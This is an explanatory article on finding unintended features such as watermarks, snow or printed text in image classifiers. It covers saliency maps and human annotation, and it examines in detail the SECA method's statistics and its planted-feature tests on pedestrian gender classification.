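# Checking image classifiers for unintended features with human-annotated explanations

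## Unintended features and why people are asked to read explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as ambulance or van, horse or sheep, harmless mole or melanoma. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn the colour values of the pixels into a score for each class through a long chain of arithmetic. Developers produce this arithmetic by training the network rather than writing it by hand. They gather images, label each with the right class, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

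A classifier can reach that agreement in a way its developers did not want. An *unintended feature* is something in an image that a classifier uses although its developers or auditors hold that it should not, such as the scenery behind an animal or a caption in the corner of a photograph. One way to look for such features is to have software explain a prediction, usually by marking the parts of the image that influenced it most, and have people say what the marked parts show. An *annotated explanation* is an explanation to which a person has added words, regions or a judgement. A developer or an outside auditor then compares the annotations with the behaviour they wanted.

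*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical auditor examining a classifier that separates ambulances from vans. The auditor wants to know whether it uses the red cross and the flashing light or the blue sky.

### How a classifier comes to use the sky

Suppose most of the ambulance pictures were taken on clear days and most of the van pictures under cloud. The network is trained only on pictures and labels, which don't specify that the cross matters and the weather does not. Labeling a picture "ambulance" whenever the top of the frame is blue would eliminate many errors, and nothing in the training procedure prevents the network from learning that rule.

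The link between sky and ambulance is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training images but not in general, since ambulances also drive in the rain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces such correlations to two origins. Some come from the world. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier that uses the water misclassifies a duck on land. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when a photographer has signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird ones. In both cases, the task makes the correlation spurious. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the classifier should use the water and ignore the bird's plumage.

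Steinmann and colleagues also list reasons why a network often learns the wrong feature when a right one is available. The wrong feature may be simpler to learn. It may also be less noisy. For example, the cross on a vehicle can be small or facing away from the camera, while the sky fills a third of the frame. And a very large network can memorise the few training pictures in which the wrong feature doesn't match the label, and still rely on that feature for the rest.

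Developers normally test a classifier on pictures it did not meet in training, but they usually get those pictures by splitting one collection at random. This exposes a network that has only memorised its training set, but not one that relies on the sky, because clear days end up in both halves. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the problem with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More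 pictures of the same kind could not have distinguished between these rules.

The same review describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used this to predict pneumonia, which is more common in some hospitals than in others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the images developers set aside for choosing between models often contain the same correlations. Developers can therefore select a faulty model, which can also pass the final test.

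A developer can check whether a classifier relies on the sky by testing it on ambulances under grey skies and vans under blue ones. This requires the developer to suspect the sky first, and any photograph contains far more possible unintended features than a developer can check this way. Explanations are supposed to show which features the classifier uses without the developer having to guess and test each one.

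### Maps, concepts and two kinds of question

A *saliency map* is a picture marking the pixels that an explanation method scores as most important for a prediction. It is usually a coloured overlay, which might show a bright patch over the ambulance's side panel or the sky.

Explanation methods define "important" differently. The simplest ones compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting maps tend to be noisy, and refinements such as SmoothGrad try to reduce the noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Each pixel $p$ ends up with a share $R_p$, and the shares add up to the score: $f(x) = \sum_p R_p$. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches, greys out random selections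 of them, records the class score each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation.

All of these are *local explanations*, each of which explains one prediction on one image. A *global explanation* summarises what a classifier uses across many images. The auditor's question about ambulances is global and is about *concepts*, which are features that people can name. A concept can be an object or part (a cross), an attribute (red), or a combination of these (a red cross with a flashing light).

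This question is also one of *validation*, which means testing a stated hypothesis about what a classifier uses. *Exploration* means looking for what it uses without a prior hypothesis. A developer exploring the same classifier would ask what it uses to tell ambulances from vans, and might find orange stripes, black wheels or the grey of the road. Exploration is harder than validation, and more valuable when it works, because validation can only test hypotheses that somebody has already thought of.

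### The horse and the source tag

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns a line of small print. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) applied LRP to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty classes of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the whole image and feeds the summary to a linear model. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks the true members of a class above everything else. Over all classes, the network scored 72.12 and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99, but for horses they were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45.

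The saliency maps for the network marked the horse, while those for the Fisher vector classifier marked the bottom left corner of the photograph, where there was a copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), by much the same group of researchers, reports such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the makers of the benchmark had gathered its images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark. The tags went unnoticed for years because nobody had looked through all ten thousand photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted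 the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

These edits are better evidence than the maps because each changes only one thing, so its effect can be seen. But each edit tests only one picture, and four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag cannot explain the whole score. Many of the pictures showed riding competitions, and part of the rest of the score came from the classifier using the hurdles.

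Researchers call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to count but was responding to the faces of the people who questioned it. The effect also occurs in models newer than Fisher vectors. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined CLIP, a widely used network that learns from images paired with text and that developers build classifiers on. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP scored 85.0% on the original test images and 80.5% after Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to all of them.

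### The husky and the wolf

The other founding example was deliberate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to know whether people can recognise a bad classifier from its explanations, so they made one. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The snow is a *planted feature*, one that researchers deliberately tie to a class so that they know what the classifier has probably learned.

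The judges were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first looked at ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions with LIME's explanations beside the same ten images. Three independent readers decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

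| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call the sample small. Every student also saw the images twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. The task was also easy. Both mistakes suggested that the classifier was using snow, which is easy to see and name, and 12 students had suspected it before seeing the explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) got much less encouraging results for faults that nobody suspects, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

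### Why a map is not yet a finding

In both cases the software produced coloured pixels, and people had to name what the bright ones showed. This is easy for a copyright tag but harder for the ambulance, where a bright patch on the side panel could mean the cross, the colour red, the white paint around it or the edge of a door. Balayn and colleagues tried automatic labelling in 2021 and found it too coarse. The segmentation software outlined the entire ambulance as one object and labelled it a bus.

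Somebody then has to check whether the feature recurs, because a local explanation holds only for its own image. Maps for different ships in the PASCAL collection, for example, marked the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. Reading maps one by one is slow, and it is easy to miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through the maps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing that their neural network identified some aeroplanes by the strip of padding at the image border. They found this only after software had grouped similar maps together. The same method split the horse maps into four groups, which the researchers could recognise as horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles. Such grouping helps, but Delzer and Bender report that it works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the correlation between feature and class.

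The last step is to decide whether the feature is acceptable, and no method computes that. Bach and colleagues thought it perfectly sensible that their classifier used rails to recognise trains and tableware to recognise dining tables. But they considered its use of water to recognise boats a defect, since it would fail on a boat out of the water. Someone else might judge the rails differently, since trains are also displayed in museums. In medicine, the judgement takes training. Adebayo and colleagues, whose examples include a hospital tag on hand X-rays, hold that only subject expertise can settle whether a signal is spurious.

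People reading explanations cannot name some unintended features. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In a large web collection, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so focal length is partly predictive of the subject. When Stojnić and colleagues recompressed training images so that the compression settings correlated with the class, the networks grew more sensitive to those settings as the correlation grew stronger. If one ambulance service had supplied all the ambulance pictures from the same model of phone, a classifier might use the traces left by that phone. Those traces have no outline and are mostly invisible, so a person looking at a saliency map would have nothing to name.

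### Developers and auditors

What readers of an explanation can do about an unintended feature depends on their access to the classifier and its training images. A *developer* has both. A developer who finds a bright corner in the map of one horse can search the training set for tags, count them, crop them out and train again. An outside *auditor*, such as a regulator, a researcher or a hospital considering buying the system, may have neither the network's internal numbers nor any training images. Many companies offer their models only as an online service that accepts a picture and returns class probabilities.

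That rules out LRP and the methods that measure sensitivity pixel by pixel, which need access to the network's internals. LIME needs only the scores, but it still needs pictures to explain, and an auditor who uses pictures of ambulances under grey skies may never find the fault. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for an auditor with no training images. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, the classifier scores it, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the description to raise the score. The output is a list of words for each class. For the ambulance classifier, an auditor would check whether the list included crosses and flashing lights, or fine weather.

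## From saliency maps to a table of named concepts

Balayn and colleagues built SECA (semantic concept extraction and analysis) to combine many local explanations into a global one. People name what the bright areas of the saliency maps show, software collects the names in a table with one row per image, and statistical tests identify the concepts associated with each prediction. Soilis built an earlier version for a master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020), which contains design choices and results that the later paper leaves out.

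### Smoothing the maps

SECA starts with a random sample of images, the classifier's prediction for each, and a saliency map for each prediction. Any local explanation method will do, so an auditor without access to the network's internals could use LIME. Balayn and colleagues chose SmoothGrad, which builds on the simplest kind of map, the one that measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel. If $S_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ on image $x$, the plain gradient map is

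$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of the speckle in these maps is meaningless. They added noise too faint to see to a photograph, then tracked the gradient at one pixel as they moved gradually from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. A gradient computed from a single image therefore depends partly on tiny, accidental variations in its pixel values.

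SmoothGrad uses an average instead. The software makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each copy, computes a gradient map for each, and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Fluctuations that differ from copy to copy tend to cancel, while pixels that matter in every copy stay bright. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this makes the explanation slightly less precise about the original image. Smilkov and colleagues preferred a noise strength $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Soilis chose 5% and ten copies after comparing maps for six images per task, and the SECA experiments used the same settings. Some noise remains in any case. Adding noise to a white pixel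 can give it a value that no real picture contains, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to such values, putting its proportion at up to 12.6%.

All these researchers chose their settings by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map for a photograph looks like. Among other things, Smilkov and colleagues checked whether the bright areas fell on the object rather than the background. This standard is awkward for an audit, because if the classifier uses the sky, a map that highlights only the ambulance will look better even though it is wrong.

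Soilis ran a more relevant comparison, using SmoothGrad, LRP and LIME to explain classifiers with planted features: a box in the corner of every picture of a woman, a line along the top, or the removal of all colour. All three methods picked up the box and the line to some extent. Soilis chose SmoothGrad mainly because its maps were easier to annotate. LRP's maps were noisier, while LIME's patches all looked equally important and changed a lot with its settings.

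### Naming what is bright

Annotators see each photograph beside a copy with the map overlaid as a half-transparent heatmap. They draw a box around each bright area and enter one word for the thing in it (the *type*, such as "cross") and one or more words for its properties (the *attributes*, such as "blue"). Soilis decided against offering a list of words to choose from, reasoning that it would steer the annotators and miss concepts nobody had thought to include. For similar reasons, the instructions leave out the classifier's task and its prediction.

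Annotators type their answers freely, so their vocabulary is messy. SECA corrects the spelling, converts everything to lower case, and merges words with similar meanings. To merge words, it uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups words with similar embeddings, and the word closest to the centre of each group becomes the group's name. For example, "belly" and "stomach" become one concept, as do "tooth" and "teeth".

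However, the embeddings don't take the picture into account. When annotators wrote "antenna" about a lobster, the algorithm grouped the word with terms for network equipment. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which matters only if the auditor wants to tell them apart.

Several people can annotate the same image, and the two versions of the method handle their disagreements differently. Soilis proposed keeping a word only if at least half of the annotators used it. SECA keeps every concept from annotators who spent more than a minimum time on the image. Soilis's rule would drop a small logo that only one of several annotators noticed, but SECA's rule also keeps one person's misreadings.

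### The table and its queries

SECA makes a column for each type, each attribute, and each pair of the two. A cell contains 1 if annotators recorded the concept in a bright area of that image, and 0 if they didn't. Four invented rows from a classifier that sorts pedestrians by gender might look like this:

| Image | Predicted class | hair | long | long hair | coat | long hair AND NOT coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
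| 1 | female | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | male | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | female | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | male | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man in image 2 has short hair and a long coat, so the columns for "hair" and "long" both contain 1. Only the paired column shows that his hair is not long. Each row lists the class the classifier predicted, even if that prediction is wrong, because the audit concerns the classifier's behaviour.

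A zero under "long hair" may mean that the person's hair is short, or that it is long but the map was bright somewhere else. "NOT long hair" therefore means only that no long hair was recorded in a bright area.

Recording a 1 also loses information, because a faint patch counts as much as a bright one. Soilis tried replacing the 1 with the average brightness inside the annotator's box, which could change a result. For example, annotators recorded a window together with the side of the vehicle in 61% of ambulances and 31% of vans, but the average brightness was so similar in the two classes that the association was no longer significant.

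For validation, an auditor writes a query such as "cross AND flashing light" or "blue sky AND NOT cross". SECA turns the query into a new column and tests it. TCAV, an earlier method for testing concepts, needs 50 to 150 example pictures per concept, whereas SECA needs only a short query once the annotation is done.

For exploration, SECA first tests every column. It then tests the NOT version of each concept that passed, along with pairwise AND combinations of those concepts. This search could miss a combination whose parts don't pass individually. Suppose a classifier predicted "female" for long hair with a bag and for short hair without one, and "male" otherwise. Hair length and bags might each fail alone, so SECA would test the pair only if an auditor thought of it.

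### Measuring the association

Suppose the classifier predicts "female" for 150 images in the sample and "male" for 150, and annotators recorded long hair in 100 of the images predicted female and 20 of those predicted male.

| | Predicted female | Predicted male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair recorded | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Long hair not recorded | 50 | 130 | 180 |

If long hair had nothing to do with the prediction, the 120 images with long hair should divide about equally, 60 and 60, and the other 180 should divide 90 and 90. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts $O_i$ and these expected counts $E_i$, each relative to the expected count:

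$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{40^2}{60} + \frac{40^2}{60} + \frac{40^2}{90} + \frac{40^2}{90} \approx 88.9$$

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no association. SECA keeps a concept when p is below 0.05. For a table of this shape, that requires a chi-square above 3.84, and the value for long hair is well above that.

Chi-square is a poor measure of strength, because doubling every count doubles it. Cramér's V corrects for the number of images $N$:

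$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the number of classes and $c$ is the number of values that a concept can take. Since a concept is either recorded or not, $c$ is always 2 and the minimum is 1. $V$ is SECA's usual typicality score and ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). For long hair, $V = \sqrt{88.9/300} \approx 0.54$. Someone who knew only whether annotators recorded long hair could guess the classifier's prediction correctly for 230 of the 300 images, or 77%.

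V has no direction. It would still be 0.54 if the two classes swapped places, so an auditor has to look at the counts to see which class the concept belongs to. "NOT long hair" has the same score as "long hair" because negating a concept only swaps the rows of the table.

### Rules and trees

SECA offers two further ways to search the table, mainly for combinations of more than two concepts. One is to look for association rules, such as "if long hair, then female". The *lift* of a rule is the share of images with the concept that belong to the class, divided by the share of all images that do:

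$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{long hair})}{P(\text{female})} = \frac{100/120}{150/300} \approx 1.67$$

A lift of 1 means no association. The maximum is one divided by the class's share of the sample, or 2 in this example. Every concept recorded in only one class reaches this maximum, whether it was recorded in three images or seventy.

Soilis encountered this problem with a planted feature. White dates marked one class and yellow dates the other, and the annotator recorded a white year 74 times in the right class and once, by mistake, in the wrong one. That error reduced the lift to 1.97 and moved one of the most important concepts to eleventh place. Requiring a minimum *support*, the share of images in which the concept and the class occur together, removes rare rules from the top of the list. But a high minimum also removes cues the classifier uses only occasionally.

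The other tool is a decision tree, which predicts the classifier's answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about concepts. An algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the images by the answer, and repeats this within each group. Each path through the tree is a rule that combines concepts with AND and NOT.

With 300 rows and 78 columns, the tree's paths soon describe chance patterns in the sample. One path in Soilis's tree for a pedestrian classifier went through "not long", "not ear", "not background" and "not black" to "road", and ended with four images predicted to be female. Balayn and colleagues advise using only the first levels of such a tree. A tree can also understate the importance of a concept that duplicates another. For the white and yellow dates, the tree gave yellow an importance of 0.92 and white only 0.05, because once a date is known to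 be yellow, checking whether it is white adds little information.

### How many concepts pass by chance

A threshold of 0.05 is reasonable for an auditor testing one hypothesis chosen in advance, but it lets through too many false alarms during exploration. If none of the 78 concepts in the pedestrian table were related to the predictions, about four would still pass ($78 \times 0.05 = 3.9$). Soilis counted 1,265 possible queries once the table included pairs and combinations, and 3,932 with the NOT operator. About 63 of the 1,265 could pass by chance. Many of these queries overlap, so false alarms would tend to come in groups that seem to confirm one another.

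A weak association can also pass the test. With 300 images and two classes, a chi-square of 3.84 corresponds to a V of only about 0.11. In one of Soilis's samples, red hair had a V of 0.12 because annotators recorded it in 4% of the images in one class and none in the other.

Balayn and colleagues therefore disregard concepts with a V below 0.2. At 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005, so fewer than one of 1,265 unrelated queries should reach it by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a V of almost exactly 0.2 for 78 concepts and about 0.24 for 1,265 queries. The threshold came from experience rather than from this calculation. Soilis had compared the results from different random samples of annotated images and found that concepts below 0.2 tended to appear in some samples and not in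 others.

This protection depends on the number of images. With 100 images, a V of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.046, so we would expect three or four of 78 unrelated concepts to reach it.

The calculation also treats every image as independent evidence. Soilis noticed that the pedestrian collection contains several photographs of some people. Ten pictures of one woman with long hair give an auditor less evidence than pictures of ten different women with long hair.

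The 0.2 cut can also hide real faults, because V depends on how often a concept occurs as well as on how closely it follows the prediction. A concept that occurs in only one class must appear in at least 12 of that class's 150 images to reach 0.2. If a hospital's tag appeared in only 11 scans but decided the prediction in all of them, an auditor who applied the cut would ignore it. The copyright tag on a fifth of the horse photographs would have scored about 0.33 against an equally large class without tags, if the maps had marked it every time.

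### Why association is not enough

Annotating more images makes chance associations rarer. It doesn't help with concepts that reliably accompany the prediction without affecting it.

Balayn and colleagues printed dates, times and city names on pedestrian photographs, in combinations that gave away the class. "Coat" also came out as significant, with a V of 0.19. The coats were next to the text, and a bright patch over the text can extend onto the coat, so an annotator who describes the whole patch records both. This would not produce an association if it happened equally in both classes, but annotators recorded a coat in 13% of the female images and 2% of the male ones.

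The 0.2 cutoff excludes the coat. For two classes of equal size, the formula above gives about 0.21 for these percentages, but Yates's correction, a common adjustment that slightly lowers chi-square in small tables, brings the score just below 0.2.

According to Balayn and colleagues, the possibly irrelevant concepts in these tests always scored below 0.2, but Soilis's full results for the earlier version are less reassuring. In the test with white and yellow dates, where the colour of the date was the only planted feature, "shirt" scored 0.62, "black shirt" 0.31 and "long hair" 0.30. The colour was enough to achieve the classifier's accuracy of at least 98.98%. The classifier may still have made some use of clothes and hair, or the highlighted areas in the maps may have extended onto shirts more often in one class.

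Similarly, a combination of concepts can score highly because of just one of them. In a test where the printed time revealed the class, "minute AND shirt" scored 0.70, but "minute" alone scored 0.93.

Even a map with perfectly sharp edges doesn't show which property of the bright area affects the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier detects bare skin at the side of the neck, and its maps are bright there in every photograph. The annotator writes "long hair" when hair covers the neck and "neck" when it doesn't. "Long hair" could then easily score 0.54, although the classifier doesn't measure hair length.

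The annotators can add to this confusion. Soilis reports that the maps sometimes marked only part of a person's hair, but the annotators could see the whole photograph and still described the hair as long or short. Soilis could not tell whether the classifier was sensitive to hair length or the annotators had introduced the idea.

Balayn and colleagues expect annotation errors to do little harm because only statistically significant concepts survive. This is fair for random errors, which mostly weaken associations. If annotators randomly missed half of the long hair in the invented example, the counts would fall to 50 and 10, and V would fall from 0.54 to 0.33. The argument doesn't apply to errors that depend on the class. Annotators don't see the prediction, but they can usually see whether the photograph shows a man or a woman, and this may influence the words they choose.

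If a classifier recognises sharks well, anything that usually appears with sharks will also appear with the prediction "shark", whether or not the classifier uses it, so only the saliency maps connect the table to what the classifier uses. One way to check that connection is to annotate the maps of two classifiers for the same photographs, since differences in the scores can't then come from the photographs. Balayn and colleagues compared fish classifiers this way, and background concepts such as grass and trees became prominent for the classifier whose training should have encouraged it to use them. This is good evidence that the table reflects differences between classifiers, though it doesn't show that each concept in the table affects the prediction.

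To show that, an auditor has to change only the concept in the picture and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph. SECA has no such step, so its output is better treated as a list of hypotheses to test this way.

### What cannot enter the table

Annotators describe only what the maps mark, so a cue that the maps miss gets no column. The same problem arises when the cue is the absence of something. In one of Soilis's tests, pictures of women had a printed date and pictures of men had a date and a time, so only the time distinguished the classes. In the women's pictures, the maps were often bright where the time would have been, but annotators had nothing there to name. The query "NOT hour" recovered the cue with a V of 0.93, but only because annotators had recorded the hour in the men's pictures. If the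 classifier had relied on the absence of something that the maps never marked in either class, no query could have found it.

Other cues appear in the saliency map but have no name, like the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied. Even visible differences can be too fine for everyday words. People can easily name only a limited number of shades, so Balayn and colleagues suggest measuring colours directly from the pixels.

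The table also leaves out some things that annotators can see. For the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location, the saliency maps would highlight the stars and moons themselves, and annotators would write "star" and "moon". The boxes they drew would record the location, but SECA puts only the words into the table. An auditor would see a very high typicality score for "star" in the class "star" and have no reason to suspect a fault.

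## Gender classification from pedestrian photographs

Balayn and colleagues tested SECA most thoroughly on a classifier that sorts pedestrians into women and men. The photographs come from PA-100K, a dataset that Liu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *HydraPlus-Net* (2017). It contains 100,000 images from surveillance video of 598 outdoor scenes, with each pedestrian labelled for 26 attributes, including gender and age. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that the labels cover only two genders and write that they found no alternative dataset.

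Soilis kept the images that were at least 75 pixels wide, shrank them to that width and cut off everything below the top 75 pixels. Soilis published the resulting 49,302 squares, which show a head and upper body, as *Gender classification of PA-100K dataset, a Pedestrian Attribute dataset* (2020). The crop removes most skirts, trousers and shoes, so hair takes up more of the picture than in the original. A classifier trained on whole bodies might have relied on other features.

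The classifier was Inception V3, a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Soilis replaced its last layer with one for two classes and continued training the whole network on the pedestrian photographs. Balayn and colleagues also list a second network, VGG16, but their examples of how the two differ concern fish, and the thesis has pedestrian results only for Inception V3. With nothing added to the photographs, the classifier was right on 76.25% of the test images, compared with about half for guessing.

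### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows what SECA's table should contain for an ordinary network, so Balayn and colleagues planted features in the photographs, trained a new classifier on each altered set, and checked whether the planted feature appeared in the table.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Planting a feature controls only the first, so the researchers still have to show that the network uses the planted feature.

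Balayn and colleagues used training accuracy to judge whether a classifier had learned the planted feature. They reasoned that if it was close to 1.0, the classifier had probably learned the feature, which was easy to pick up. On its own this is weak evidence, because a large network can also reach near-perfect training accuracy by memorising its training images. The thesis also reports test results, which are better evidence. On test images with planted text, all four classifiers scored at least 98.98%, more than 22 points above the classifier trained without text. Memorising faces or clothes can't explain this, since Liu and colleagues kept all the images from each tracking sequence in the same part of the dataset, so the text must have supplied most of the improvement.

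These results don't show that the classifiers used only the text. A more direct check would be to add the men's text to a woman's photograph and see whether the prediction changes, but neither Soilis nor Balayn and colleagues report doing this. In their experiments with planted features, Adebayo and colleagues calculated a separate score to confirm that a classifier based its decisions on the planted feature.

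### What the table recovered

Four of the five planted sets used printed text, and the fifth used the direction people were facing. The scores are Cramér's V.

| Planted set | Women's photographs | Men's photographs | Main concepts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date | Date and time | hour 0.93, minute 0.93, hour AND minute 0.90 |
| Colour | White date | Yellow date | yellow year 0.96, yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
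| City | Half: date. Half: date, time and city | Half: date and time. Half: date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50, city AND NOT hour 0.46, city AND hour 0.45 |
| Colour and time | Half: white date. Half: yellow date and time | Half: yellow date. Half: white date and time | yellow hour 0.60, yellow minute 0.60, white minute 0.53 |
| Orientation | Seen from behind | Seen from the front | hair 0.71, neck 0.61, long hair 0.51, cheek 0.48 |

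Balayn and colleagues state that they annotated 300 images for every task. Soilis reports 200 for each of the text sets. Most of the scores in the two sources match to two decimal places, so the published results for those sets probably come from 200 images each.

Balayn and colleagues contradict themselves about the time set. They describe the set-up as having the time on the men's photographs, as in the table above, but their results associate "hour" and "minute" with the female class and the absence of these concepts with the male class. The thesis consistently puts the time on the men's photographs, so the classes are most likely reversed in the results text. The scores don't show which version is right, because V would be 0.93 either way.

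In the colour set, yellow scored higher than white. All the women's pictures had a white year, but annotators recorded it in only about three quarters of them. This would make sense if the classifier relied mainly on yellow and treated its absence as a sign of a woman, since one colour is enough to separate the classes.

The city set is harder, because neither the city nor the time gives away the class. Half of the women's pictures and half of the men's have a city name, and the same is true of the time. A picture belongs to the female class if it has both or neither. The scores of about 0.5 look mediocre beside 0.93, but they are close to the highest possible. Suppose the sample contains 100 women and 100 men, and annotators record "city AND hour" in all 50 of the women's pictures that have both and in none of the men's. Then

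$$\chi^2 = \frac{25^2}{25} + \frac{25^2}{25} + \frac{25^2}{75} + \frac{25^2}{75} \approx 66.7, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{66.7}{200}} \approx 0.58$$

Each combination can identify only half of one class. An auditor who knew the whole rule could enter "(city AND hour) OR (NOT city AND NOT hour)", which could score up to 1. The same limit of about 0.58 applies to the set with colour and time. A random sample with slightly more yellow times than expected would explain a score of 0.60 there.

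SECA's later search procedure can miss combinations like the one in the city set, because neither "city" nor "hour" reached 0.2 alone. Soilis's version creates the columns for combined concepts before running any tests, which takes more work but finds such combinations.

Some concepts scored well above 0.2 although they carried no information about the class. Every photograph in the colour set had a day printed on it, but "day" scored 0.45 because the saliency maps marked the day more often when it was yellow. An auditor who looked only at this concept might conclude that the classifier relied on the presence of a date, when it actually relied on the colour. Here "yellow" scored far enough above "day" to prevent that mistake, but the right concept might not stand out so clearly with a less obvious feature.

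### Men from the front, women from behind

For the orientation set, Balayn and colleagues used PA-100K's orientation labels to select men facing the camera and women facing away, without adding anything to the pictures. They expected the classifier to use hair for women and faces for men, and the results in the table matched. "Hair" scored 0.71, but wasn't significant for the classifier trained on the ordinary photographs. "Jaw" and "nose" appeared among the weaker concepts for men.

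This is less convincing than the text results. The classifier scored 90.46% on test images, so it was either not using orientation perfectly or combining it with other cues. The comparison between the two classifiers is also a problem, because the annotated photographs differed too. A woman seen from behind has no visible nose, so any classifier whose maps were bright around the head would produce an association between noses and men in these photographs, even if it had learned nothing from the selection. Balayn and colleagues could have ruled this out by using the same photographs for both classifiers, as they did with the fish.

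### What the annotators knew

The annotators, Soilis and the doctoral student supervising the thesis, knew what they had planted. They discussed which features to record, how finely to divide them and what to call them, and then only one of them annotated each set. Balayn and colleagues explain that they used trained annotators to keep the ambiguity of crowd workers' answers out of the experiment, which is reasonable for testing the pipeline. If SECA had failed with untrained annotators, nobody could have told whether the maps, the words or the statistics caused the failure.

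But the results depended heavily on the annotator's choice of words. If a stranger annotated the city set and wrote "text" for every bright caption, "text" would have no association with gender, provided the maps marked the captions equally often in both classes. In the set with colour and time, "yellow text" and "white text" would be equally common among women and men. The planted feature would then appear in the table only if the annotator separated the hour from the day, which is an odd thing to do without a reason to think that the hour matters. A careful stranger might do it anyway, but these experiments can't show how often.

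The planted features were also unusually easy to find. Printed text has sharp edges, is easy to name and does not belong in a street scene, and in these sets it determined the class in every picture. The copyright tag in the PASCAL collection appeared on only a fifth of the horse photographs. Balayn and colleagues did not report how the scores fell as the planted feature became rarer.

The text experiments therefore show that if a saliency map marks a feature and an annotator names it precisely, SECA ranks it at the top of the table, even when the feature is a combination of two things. They don't show whether someone who suspected nothing would find the feature, which would have to be tested with uninformed annotators.

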